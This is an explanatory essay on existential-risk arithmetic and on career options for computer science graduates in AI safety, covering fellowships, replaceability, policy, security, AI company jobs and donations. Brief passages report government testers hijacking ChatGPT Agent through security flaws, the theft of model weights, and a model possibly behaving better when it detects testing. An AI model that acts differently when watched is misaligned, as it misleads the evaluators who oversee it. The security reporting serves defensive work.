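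The value becomes astronomical again only if the risk is high now but will soon fall sharply and stay low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. It makes sense for someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead if they survive, to spend almost everything on surviving the weekend. Someone who faces the same danger every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

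The next table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk starts at 20% per century and then falls.

| Risk per century after the drop | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting as one group instead of rival nations. But India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so even complete unity would give them less than seven times as much reason to protect everyone as they have now. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that societies will spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that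 the worst dangers come from new technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device built to push asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century.

These replies show that nobody has made a strong case for the hypothesis, but they don't show that it is false. Thorstad also leaves aside the argument that matters most here, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by helping people manage every other risk. If that is right, making AI safe gains much more than one century's survival. But in one version of the idea, a single entity controls civilisation, and this could turn into permanent totalitarianism, which people also count as an existential catastrophe.

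The model is crude in other ways too. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, which Muñoz Morán wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends it by working in years instead of centuries, letting risk and value change in any way over time, and accounting for how long an intervention's effect lasts. A law that restricts computing power for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years. Muñoz Morán argues that the usual quick estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk are right only in a few special cases.

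In one of Thorstad's examples, the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, or 20% in total, and then drops to 0.01% a year for the rest of a 10,000-year future. If every year has the same value, halving the risk for the next five years gains about 29 years of human existence. Without the drop, it would gain about 2.5 years, which is Thorstad's fv for each of the five years. A fairly modest period of safety therefore makes the work more than ten times as valuable, but its value is still far from astronomical.

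The possibility that the danger will pass can matter even if you think it unlikely. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that the risk will be 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards, and a 99% chance that it will stay at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 1% × 160v + 99% × 0.1v, or about 1.7v. That is 17 times what it would be worth if you were certain that the risk would never fall, and nearly all of that value comes from the future you consider very unlikely. A 1% chance is far higher than the mugger's odds, but someone who relies on a much smaller chance to make the future astronomically valuable is again multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number.

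## Whether a computer science graduate should assume that research is best

Someone can decide that AI safety is worth a career and still not know which job to take. Computer science graduates often assume that it should be research, because the best-known safety work is technical and so is their training. Written out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. A shortage of technical research is what mainly holds back AI safety.
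2. A computer science degree gives its holder an advantage in that research.
3. This graduate would add to the research, and would not just take the place of someone equally good.
4. Nothing else this graduate could do would help more.

The argument needs all four. If a graduate is 80% sure of each and treats them as independent, they should be only about 41% sure that all of them are true.

### What employers lack

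There is a good case that a shortage of research holds the field back. Laws can require developers to show that an AI system is safe, but researchers still have to work out how to show it. Employers want researchers too. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders on behalf of MATS, whose fellowship pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Technical organisations strongly preferred "iterators", people who can quickly run experiments within an existing line of research.

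But these organisations already had plenty of junior applicants and too few senior researchers to supervise them. Each one can supervise only a few juniors before the work suffers, so many organisations hire only people who need very little supervision, even when they could afford more staff. The field can therefore be short of researchers and still have more graduates who want to become researchers than it can take on.

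*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. That is more than three times the technical staff in the 2025 count of the field, so even if the count was too low, the fellowships seem to be training people faster than organisations can take them on. The review and Teichman's interviews suggest these shortages:

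| Type of work | Who is hard to find |
|---|---|
| Research | People who can set a direction and supervise others |
| Research management | People who can run researchers' projects, even if they are not great researchers themselves |
| Engineering at AI companies | Senior software engineers who can work on very large systems |
| Security | People who can protect AI systems; nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills |
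| Policy | People who understand both the technology and how governments work |
| Operations | Experienced managers who also know the field |

A survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations also supports this view. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that they struggled to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI, but does not list technical researchers.

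Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, thinks the field also needs more people to start organisations. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he reports that applications from mentors were growing by half each year, while the number of working researchers grew by only a quarter. He acknowledges that he has a conflict of interest because he is a founder himself. One critic replied that large employers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can already absorb "tons of talent".

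These needs change. In interviews that MATS published in 2024, safety teams at the largest AI companies mainly wanted iterators, while organisations of 10 to 30 people were more interested in "amplifiers", who manage and support other people's research. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations Teichman spoke to expected "connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. MATS has not formally checked how accurate its 2024 report turned out to be, so a student shouldn't rely heavily on this forecast.

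People who hear about a shortage of researchers can also easily overestimate their own chances of being hired. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research* describes someone who had heard about "talent gaps" in the effective altruism community and assumed that a generally capable person would find work there fairly easily. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the field lacks people who can lead research. A new graduate can help fill that gap only by becoming able to lead research.

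### What a degree prepares someone for

Technical safety work includes at least three kinds of job, which require different things beyond a degree:

- **Theory** tries to prove things about AI systems, including ones that nobody has built. It takes original mathematics, and good judgement about which problems matter, because there may be no experiment to reveal a mistake.
- **Experimental machine learning** trains, tests or looks inside existing models. It takes practice in training models, careful experimental design, and the ability to tell an interesting result from an accident.
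- **Engineering** turns research into something that works in a product. A change that stops a model from giving harmful answers must not make it worse at writing code or following instructions. Teichman found that this takes senior software skills, which people usually develop over years in industry, and that AI companies mostly fill these jobs from their existing staff.

A computer science graduate starts ahead of most people. Anthropic's fellowship does not require a doctorate, machine learning experience or published papers, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today* (2026), a notice from an American engineering school. The main technical requirement is strong Python programming. But nearly everyone else who applies can program too, so this skill gives the graduate little advantage over them.

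MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis hosted outside the programme's main website, gives the weights used to score applicants to the experimental track in summer 2026. Research skills counted for 50%, technical ability for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Within technical ability, machine learning engineering counted for half, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%. So software engineering and mathematics, which most computer science degrees teach thoroughly, made up only 17.5% of the score.

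A companion analysis by MATS (2026) found that a coding test predicted who got into the programme, but not how highly mentors later rated them. This doesn't show that programming is unimportant, because most of the people who got in had probably done well on the test, so their scores varied little. But once someone programs well enough, getting better at it may not make them a better researcher. Teichman's report describes "research taste" as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. It means spotting promising questions, keeping projects to a sensible size and deciding what to do next without constant guidance.

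A doctorate is one way to learn that. Leaving aside whether there is time, the case for it is fairly strong. Doctoral students spend years choosing questions, finding out that some were bad, and defending their results to reviewers. Employers told Teichman that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work independently. The MATS analysis found that an applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal across several cohorts. A university supervisor can also provide some of the mentoring that safety organisations lack. This may matter most in theoretical research, where a beginner can easily spend a year on a hopeless problem.

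The case against a doctorate is that employers care much more about evidence of ability than about the title. Teichman's interviewees preferred candidates they had worked with or had heard about from a colleague they trusted. They gave less weight to credentials and even to publications, and ordinary academic references hardly helped, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A student can also spend four years on a topic that suits the supervisor but has little to do with safety. So a doctorate makes most sense with a supervisor who will support work on a useful question and knows people in the field. It is a poor choice for someone who only wants the qualification, especially if they hope to become an engineer.

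### Would someone else have done the work?

Replaceability was one of 80,000 Hours' key ideas in its early years. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations appears to save 100 lives, but saves far fewer if the hospital would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* used the same idea to defend well-paid jobs in harmful industries. If you refuse a job in investment banking, someone else will take it, and they will probably donate less of their salary than you would.

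80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) revised this advice. It still accepted that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but said that nobody usually knows how much smaller, for three reasons:

- The employer might not find anyone else.
- The best candidate may be much better than the next one.
- The person who misses out can do something useful elsewhere.

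The organisation apologised for having sometimes presented too simple a view, which may have put people off valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

The effect on the person who misses out can be large. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that one hire sets off a chain of replacements. Suppose a graduate would produce 10 units of useful research in a safety job, and the runner-up would produce 9. The graduate adds 1 unit in that job. If the runner-up then produces 6 units in another safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty, the graduate has added 7 units in total. If someone else would have produced 5 units in that second job, and now leaves the field, the total is 2.

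The runner-up may also leave safety altogether. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that people you displace may pursue goals quite different from yours. If the runner-up goes to work on making AI more powerful, a graduate who thinks that is dangerous should count that against taking the job. In other cases, a new recruit doesn't displace anyone. Kuhn notes in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some firms hire everyone who meets their standard.

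Neither picture fully describes AI safety employers. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 25 interviews with employers and experienced people trying to enter the field, describes one job that attracted 670 applications. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 candidates in a round who looked qualified to go further. Yet jobs stay open for months, and some employers would rather leave one empty than risk hiring the wrong person. The person who takes a job may add very little if the employer would otherwise have hired another qualified candidate, but a great deal if it would have hired nobody. 80,000 Hours suggests asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you.

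### What fellowships show

Fellowships are now the usual way into technical safety research, and most are very hard to enter. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, according to Kidd. In summer 2026 it made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants, or 5.7%. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3%.

Anyone who turned down MATS that summer was probably easy to replace, because its waiting list had 63 people, all ranked by mentors. But the review also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so a strong applicant to one of those may not displace anyone.

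Most people who complete a fellowship seem to stay in the field. MATS says 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, down from about 80% in an earlier announcement. More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company to work on safety full time. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay looked at LinkedIn data on more than 600 alumni of several programmes and also found that around 80% stayed. He worked quickly, relied partly on his own judgement of which jobs counted as AI safety, and could include only people who had listed their fellowship on LinkedIn.

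None of this shows how much difference the fellowships made. MATS chooses about one applicant in twenty, and many of those it chooses might have found safety jobs anyway. Following the 63 people on the waiting list to see how many enter the field without the fellowship would be more informative.

In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni by MATS, 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A better CV, more connections and a good reference can help someone win a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have got, so only better skills clearly add to the field as a whole. The survey probably overstates the programme's benefits, because only 123 people answered and successful alumni were more likely to do so.

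### Do new researchers add noise?

Some people think more researchers could make the field worse. One critic of Kidd's article argued that money and prestige attract people who learn to look like good researchers, which makes the real ones harder to recognise. The critic claimed that half of recent MATS fellows could hardly explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Another commenter thought MATS had replaced mentors who worked on the real problems with mentors who worked on easy, useless ones.

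Kidd denied both that half the fellows were so ignorant and that their quality had fallen. He said that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently risen. In the MATS analysis, average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, which shows neither a steady rise nor a decline. As the critic noted, mentors who mainly want machine learning skills will give high ratings to fellows who have them, so those mentors' ratings can't show whether the research was worth doing.

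A common reply to the complaint about fashion is that newcomers crowd into a few topics while narrower ones are almost empty. Kidd lists several areas that he thinks could take more people, including AI control (research on using AI systems safely even if their aims are bad) and the safety of models that anyone can download. Neither he nor his critics counted the people in each area, so "almost empty" is hard to check. Security is one of the better examples, because employers want those skills and very few programmes teach them for AI safety.

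A topic with fewer applicants is not always easier to enter. In summer 2026, 1,683 people applied to MATS's experimental track and 277 to its track on computing infrastructure, with some applying to both. But 6.4% of the experimental applicants received an offer from MATS, compared with 2.2% of the infrastructure applicants. A narrow topic probably best suits someone who already has a rare skill it requires, such as experience with computer hardware.

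### Why the better programmer might choose another job

Even someone who would be a good researcher may do more good in a different job. Suppose an organisation needs one researcher and one security engineer, and has two candidates. The table shows how much good each would do per year, in invented units.

| | Research | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 7 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 |

Ana is a better programmer than Ben and would be better at either job. She would be slightly better at research than at security. If Ana does research and Ben does security, they produce 8 + 2 = 10 units. If they swap, they produce 7 + 6 = 13. Ana gives up only 1 unit by leaving research, while Ben would give up 4. Her comparative advantage is therefore in security, even though she is the best researcher available.

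Ana's best choice depends on what Ben does. If he insists on working in security and the organisation would employ him there, Ana should do research, because otherwise the research job stays empty. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* concludes that comparative advantage matters when people coordinate to fill a limited number of jobs, and may matter less in large groups. It recommends starting with the job where you would do the most good if you ignored coordination, then adjusting if you learn enough about other people's options.

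Hiring managers can supply some of that information. A graduate can ask how much better they would be than the next candidate, what that candidate would do if not hired, and how large an annual donation the employer would accept instead of hiring the graduate.

Research jobs in AI safety will often go to the wrong person, because so many people train for research and so few for the work around it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that most organisers of university AI safety groups want to be researchers, partly because they study computer science and partly because technical jobs tend to pay better. Yet a manager who made six researchers 20% more productive would add as much research as hiring 1.2 more researchers.

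The best defence of the fourth premise is that most of the other shortages are of experienced people. A 22-year-old can't become a head of operations just because the field needs one, and may have spent years getting good at the technical work they enjoy. If they are suited to research, that can easily outweigh a general shortage of managers. But several of the leaders in Barnes's survey said that one to three years of relevant experience, plus a course or fellowship on AI safety, could be enough for roles outside technical research.

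### Cheap tests of fit

A graduate can find out a lot before committing to a doctorate or leaving a job. One inexpensive test is to reproduce the main result of a recent safety paper on a small model, then try to answer a question the paper left open. Reproducing the result tests engineering, while choosing the next question begins to test research taste. Barnes's respondents strongly recommended publishing such work because it shows employers what someone can do. For a fair comparison, the graduate could spend about as long on another kind of work, such as a security project or organising a course.

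Applying for fellowships is another test, but the time required varies. yeedrag (2025) reports in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* spending 22 hours on a MATS application, including a three-hour work test, and not getting a place. Pivotal, another fellowship, estimates in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* that most people need two to four hours for its application. It adds that applicants learn something about their current fit even if they are rejected.

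Applicants can learn very little from one rejection, though. Suppose a fifth of applicants would make good researchers, and a fellowship accepts 15% of those and 3.4% of the others, for an overall rate of 5.7%. One rejection lowers an applicant's chance of being in the good group from 20% to 18%. Five rejections lower it to about 12% if the decisions are independent, and by less if every fellowship makes the same mistakes. Such mistakes are likely, since information from applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three MATS cohorts. Employers and fellowships also often give no reason for a rejection, so an applicant may not know whether they lacked ability, experience or luck.

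How far an application gets is more useful. In summer 2026, about 36% of MATS applicants reached the stage where mentors reviewed them. Getting that far several times is some reason to continue, and never getting there, even after a year of practice, is a reason to reconsider. People who reapply to MATS do better than first-time applicants, though this may be partly because the weakest don't try again.

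The best evidence of whether a graduate is suited to research is a candid opinion from an experienced researcher who has seen their work. It helps to decide in advance what would count as failure. A reasonable rule is to try two or three projects of about a month each, on different topics and with at least one outside reviewer. A graduate should stop aiming for research if, by the end, they still need someone to tell them what to try next, the reviewers would not want to supervise them, and they have done better with the same effort in another kind of work. If only one of these is true, it may be worth spending another month on a project with a better mentor. If all three are true, they would spend years on a doctorate only to reach the same conclusion.

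## Other ways to use a computer science degree

A graduate who turns out not to suit research can still use computing to reduce a catastrophic risk. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute advises people who want to enter the field that there is no equivalent of a pre-medical course and that they can start from almost any background. The adviser who wrote this began in engineering, took a doctorate in geography and then held a fellowship in environmental psychology.

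According to GCRI, most people train either in engineering and natural science or in policy, social science and the humanities, and few do both well. Yet it says nearly every job in the field needs some of each. It lists writing code for safe AI systems as one of the rare exceptions, but thinks even those programmers often benefit from understanding policy, social science and the humanities.

### Advising governments

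GCRI's adviser once took a course from John Kelmelis, an expert on satellite and aerial imaging who had gone to work at the US State Department. Colleagues there kept asking him about unrelated sciences. When he said he lacked the expertise, they told him, more or less, that he was a scientist and could figure it out. The story is old, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions newer, unpublished evidence that AI policy has the same shortage of scientific expertise.

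The EU's AI Act shows what such a person can add. Regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Engineers usually estimate that number with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Somebody then has to decide whether to count the computing used to generate artificial training text, which could push the model over, and notice that developers can now make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer after training, which the formula leaves out. A lawyer working alone could easily miss both points, and the answers determine which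 companies have to follow the stricter rules.

The weakest point of this route is that advisers don't make the decisions. A minister can ignore good advice, and the next government can repeal a law based on it. The jobs are also hard to get, because many require a particular citizenship or a security clearance, and most are in capitals such as Washington or Brussels. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for AI policy, and guesses that several hundred people complete them each year. The paper is less certain about policy than about any other part of the field, because the fullest public account of what employers want dates from 2023.

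### Testing and securing AI systems

Governments and independent organisations test AI models to find dangers that the developers missed or would rather not disclose. The work is close to research, but much of it is software engineering, such as building realistic tasks and running a model through them thousands of times. Some people move into it from AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute.

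In September 2025, OpenAI reported that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could have controlled that computer remotely and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

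That was an ordinary security problem, not a catastrophe, but finding something worse would take the same skills. The main weakness of testing is that it depends on other people, because a company can refuse access or release the model anyway. A model may also behave better than usual if it detects that it is being tested. A graduate can try the work cheaply, because the UK institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, which anyone can use to build a test.

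Information security has a more direct effect. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) describes 38 ways to steal weights and concludes that companies would need to invest much more over several years to stop the most capable attackers. The break-in at Hugging Face made clear that developers also need to contain AI agents.

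Employers want cybersecurity skills, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that regulators need them too. The paper treats the length of the shortage as less certain, because models such as Claude Mythos Preview are very good at cybersecurity. They could do much of the defenders' work, or lead to far more attacks. Most graduates would also need some years in ordinary security jobs first. That experience would still be useful if they later left AI safety, which makes this one of the less risky choices.

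### The dispute over jobs at AI companies

Many of the jobs in testing and security are inside the companies that build the most powerful AI. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, heavily revised in August 2024), by 80,000 Hours, draws on three surveys of people 80,000 Hours considers experts, and its recommendation is "it's complicated".

One argument for working at an AI company is that employees can study stronger models with more computing power than outsiders have, and they know the people who would have to adopt any safety measure they invent. A company can also influence its competitors. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied safety measures to its models' abilities, and 80,000 Hours thinks this prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones within a year. Employees sometimes win concessions too. *What should you do next?* says that OpenAI gave clarifications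 and commitments to staff who raised concerns about the company's political activities.

The case against working at AI companies is that most jobs there help build powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to make it safe. This includes jobs that don't involve working on models, such as marketing. 80,000 Hours calls this simple argument very powerful. It also warns that colleagues and a large salary can gradually change what a person believes, or make it hard to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

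Harsher critics think even the safety jobs do harm, because respected researchers make the company more credible to regulators and recruits. They doubt that a new employee will have much influence. Companies show their most sensitive information to senior staff, an employee can usually blow the whistle only once, and the danger may never be obvious enough to convince outsiders. Some of OpenAI's safety-focused employees resigned in spring 2024, which suggests that people with more influence than a new graduate found they still didn't have enough. Critics also argue that anyone good enough to be hired could do useful research elsewhere.

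Two common defences of working on more powerful AI are weaker than they look. The first is that somebody else would take the job. 80,000 Hours replies that a company offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, the person who accepts will probably do more harm than the runner-up would. The second is that slowing down now could make progress more sudden later, because if factories kept making chips while AI companies held back, the companies would have a huge stock of computing power when they resumed. But chip makers expand largely because AI companies buy so many chips, so a slowdown would probably reduce that stock too.

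80,000 Hours also thought in 2024 that building larger models did the most to speed up progress, and that technical work done after a model's main training did less. This distinction is now a poor guide, because companies have since used further training after that stage to make models much better at reasoning and programming.

A graduate can settle some of this by asking whether the job would reduce the risk even if they never persuaded anyone senior. Protecting model weights from theft probably would, but writing product features in the hope of improving the company's culture would not. 80,000 Hours agrees that influencing the culture shouldn't be a main reason to join. If a job passes this test, it is sensible to decide before starting what would justify resigning, and to keep enough savings to do so.

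### Detecting pandemics early

Jeff Kaufman rejoined Google in 2017 to earn money to give away. He doubted this was how he could do the most good, but had found nothing else that suited him. In June 2022 he left for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project to detect new pandemics early by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater. He explained in *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2022) that effective altruism had much more money than before, so his donations mattered less. He had also been sceptical of work on existential risk because people could rarely tell whether they were succeeding, but now saw several areas where they could.

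Spotting epidemics early in wastewater is largely a computing problem. Most genetic material in wastewater is unrelated to human disease, so the software has to pick out a few fragments of virus from an enormous number of others and detect when one kind is becoming more common. Early detection matters because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, a system that raises the alarm 20 days sooner does so five doublings earlier, when one thirty-second as many people are infected, perhaps 10,000 instead of 320,000.

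Programmers can also make it harder to obtain a dangerous pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested part of a known toxin or virus. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that this software often missed them. The few programmers who found this gap mostly closed it with updated software, which caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Nobody knows whether an attacker would have used the gap.

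The main weakness of detection is that an alarm is useful only if officials act on it. In early 2020 many governments had weeks of warning about COVID-19 and did little with them. Detection work also doesn't prevent an AI takeover, so it suits someone who thinks engineered pandemics are a comparable danger, or who would be much better at it than at AI safety.

### Running organisations and arguing in public

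A good head of operations can let an organisation hire several more researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that organisations can usually find accountants and lawyers outside the field, but not people to run a fellowship or choose which projects to support, because those jobs require knowing who does what in the field and why. It reports that these openings often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. GCRI finds a similar shortage of research managers, since many researchers prefer to work alone.

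A computer science degree helps here mostly by making it easier to judge technical work and talk to the people who do it. The evidence of a shortage is largely anecdotal and concerns experienced people who already know the field. Even experienced people have difficulty getting in. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience called the move the most complicated career change they had made. A new graduate could start as an assistant to someone senior, which GCRI recommends as a way to learn leadership. Founding an organisation straight after university is riskier, and if it fails, it may also have taken up the time of experienced people who tried to help.

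Writing for the public can reach far more people than any of these jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, which the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had read. A technical background helps a writer avoid basic mistakes and show people what AI can do instead of describing it. But there is little evidence that *AI 2027* changed any policy through Vance, and Kokotajlo had credibility that a recent graduate lacks. Someone who wants to try this can write in the evenings and will find out fairly quickly whether anyone well informed takes the work seriously.

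### Is the field short of money or people?

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate a large part of the income. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* argues that someone better suited to a high-paying job than to direct work may contribute more by paying for someone else to do that work. Computing has long been one of the easiest ways for a new graduate to earn a high salary. How much good the donations do depends on how much money the field already has.

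That could soon change a great deal, because Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes the charitable pledges that came with the sale:

| Source | Value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion at the price on 23 November | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges, plus the company's matching shares | About $76 billion at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
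| The seven founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares | $112 billion at the initial price | Up to a year after the sale, or later |

AI safety may receive much less than these sums. The shares were below $95 within days, and the company's filing says that the founders' pledges are revocable and not legally binding. Employees can put their shares into funds that have no deadline for giving money to charities. Most of the money may also go to other causes. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report, describes charities for global poverty and wild animals that are preparing for a share.

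TechCrunch estimated that employees themselves have pledged about $23 billion. If even 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be $230 million, which a software engineer giving $40,000 a year would need 5,750 years to match. If returns are logarithmic, tripling the field's funding would make each additional dollar worth about a third as much.

Another option is to evaluate grants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts only a few dozen people worldwide who do this for AI safety, already too few for the field's needs in April 2026. "Deploying philanthropic capital is hard", Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press. So the field appears to lack capable people more than money, and this gap will probably grow in 2027 if the pledges turn into donations.

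Donations from software engineers can still be useful. The new money has mostly not arrived, and the collapse of FTX showed the risk of organisations counting on a fortune before they receive it. US tax law largely prevents private foundations from paying for lobbying, but individuals can. Donors whose wealth depends on Anthropic's share price may also be reluctant to support campaigns that would restrict the company. The field's shortage of experienced grant evaluators and research leaders also doesn't mean that it needs more beginners.

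A more immediate problem is getting the well-paid job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found no widespread loss of jobs to AI in the United States. But employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development, was 19% lower than among their peers. That figure doesn't measure a particular graduate's chance of being hired, and a strong programmer with an offer may hardly be affected. Still, a plan to earn a large salary for a decade and donate from it is less dependable than it was when Kaufman returned to Google. Someone who follows this plan has reason to donate as they go, and to choose a job that teaches skills the field needs, such as security.

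### Should AI dominate career advice at all?

In the 2019 Effective Altruism Forum post *Does 80,000 Hours focus too much on AI risk?*, a writer asked whether career advice had become too narrow. The writer thought that advanced AI might be many decades away, that nobody knew which safety work was useful, and that more than 99.9% of people could not do productive safety research. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that only two of its nine priority careers were directly about AI safety. A researcher whose optimism the post had cited added that his 90% confidence in a good outcome still left a 10% chance of catastrophe.

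80,000 Hours has since moved much further in the direction the writer disliked. In early 2025 it announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people deal with AGI. Eight of the 16 leading careers it lists in 2026 are specifically about AI, though it still includes global health and climate change among the world's core problems.

Progress in AI has weakened the 2019 argument about distant dates, but a better version doesn't depend on those dates. If an influential adviser overestimates how much an extra person reduces the risk from AI, thousands of people make the same mistake at once. If people chose for themselves, their mistakes would partly cancel out. Most people who follow the advice will fail to get the jobs, and someone who would be outstanding at running vaccination programmes may do much less good as an average AI policy analyst. On this view, advisers should start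 from what a person does unusually well and treat AI as one problem among several.

The usual reply is that AI will transform the other causes too. People working on pandemics have to consider AI systems that can help design a virus, and people working on poverty have to consider what happens to poor countries if machines do most of the work. AI safety also needs a wider range of people than it did in 2019. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Wiblin that "whatever your skills are", there is probably a way to use them.

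The reply is a good reason for people in every field to follow AI closely, but it doesn't show that they should leave their fields. A child who gets a malaria net next year benefits whether or not AI transforms the economy ten years later. Karnofsky's point is also only about what work would be useful, and there may be no one who will pay a particular person to do it. Advice that begins with AI makes most sense for people who have no strong alternative yet, including many computer science students.

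### One graduate with three options

Suppose a graduate has an offer of a one-year policy fellowship and an offer of a well-paid software job. The graduate could also turn both down and spend a year trying to get a post in safety research. The example counts what each choice would add over five years, in units of one average researcher's work for a year. All the numbers are invented:

- There is a 15% chance of getting a research post after the first year, which then adds 1 unit a year for four years.
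- The fellowship year adds a quarter of a unit. It has a 40% chance of leading to a policy job, which then adds 1 unit a year for four years.
- In the software job, the graduate donates $40,000 a year. If it costs $200,000 to employ a researcher, that adds 0.2 units a year.
- If research or policy doesn't work out, the graduate takes the software job a year late.

The research attempt is worth 15% × 4 + 85% × 0.8, or 1.28 units. The fellowship is worth 0.25 + 40% × 4 + 60% × 0.8, or 2.33 units, and the software job is worth 5 × 0.2, or 1 unit. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

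| Change | Research | Policy | Software job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| The chance of a research post is 30% | 1.76 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| Each donated dollar does a third as much | 0.83 | 2.01 | 0.33 |
| There is only a 50% chance of finding the software job a year later | 0.94 | 2.09 | 1.00 |
| Policy work is worth a fifth as much | 1.28 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The graduate will probably worry most about the chance of getting a research post, but that chance would have to rise from 15% to about 48% for research to be the best option. Donations would have to do more than three and a half times as much good for the software job to be best, and the new money from Anthropic makes that less likely. A weak job market can make trying for a research post the worst option, but it hardly affects the fellowship.

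The ranking depends on how valuable policy work is. If a year of it is worth less than about 43% of a year of research, the fellowship no longer comes first, and at 20% it comes last. Nobody can estimate that value to within a factor of two, and it could be negative if the graduate helped pass a bad law. The graduate could ask former fellows which decisions they affected, and ask the officials who made those decisions whether they agree. They would learn more that way than from more applications and salary comparisons, which won't settle the question.
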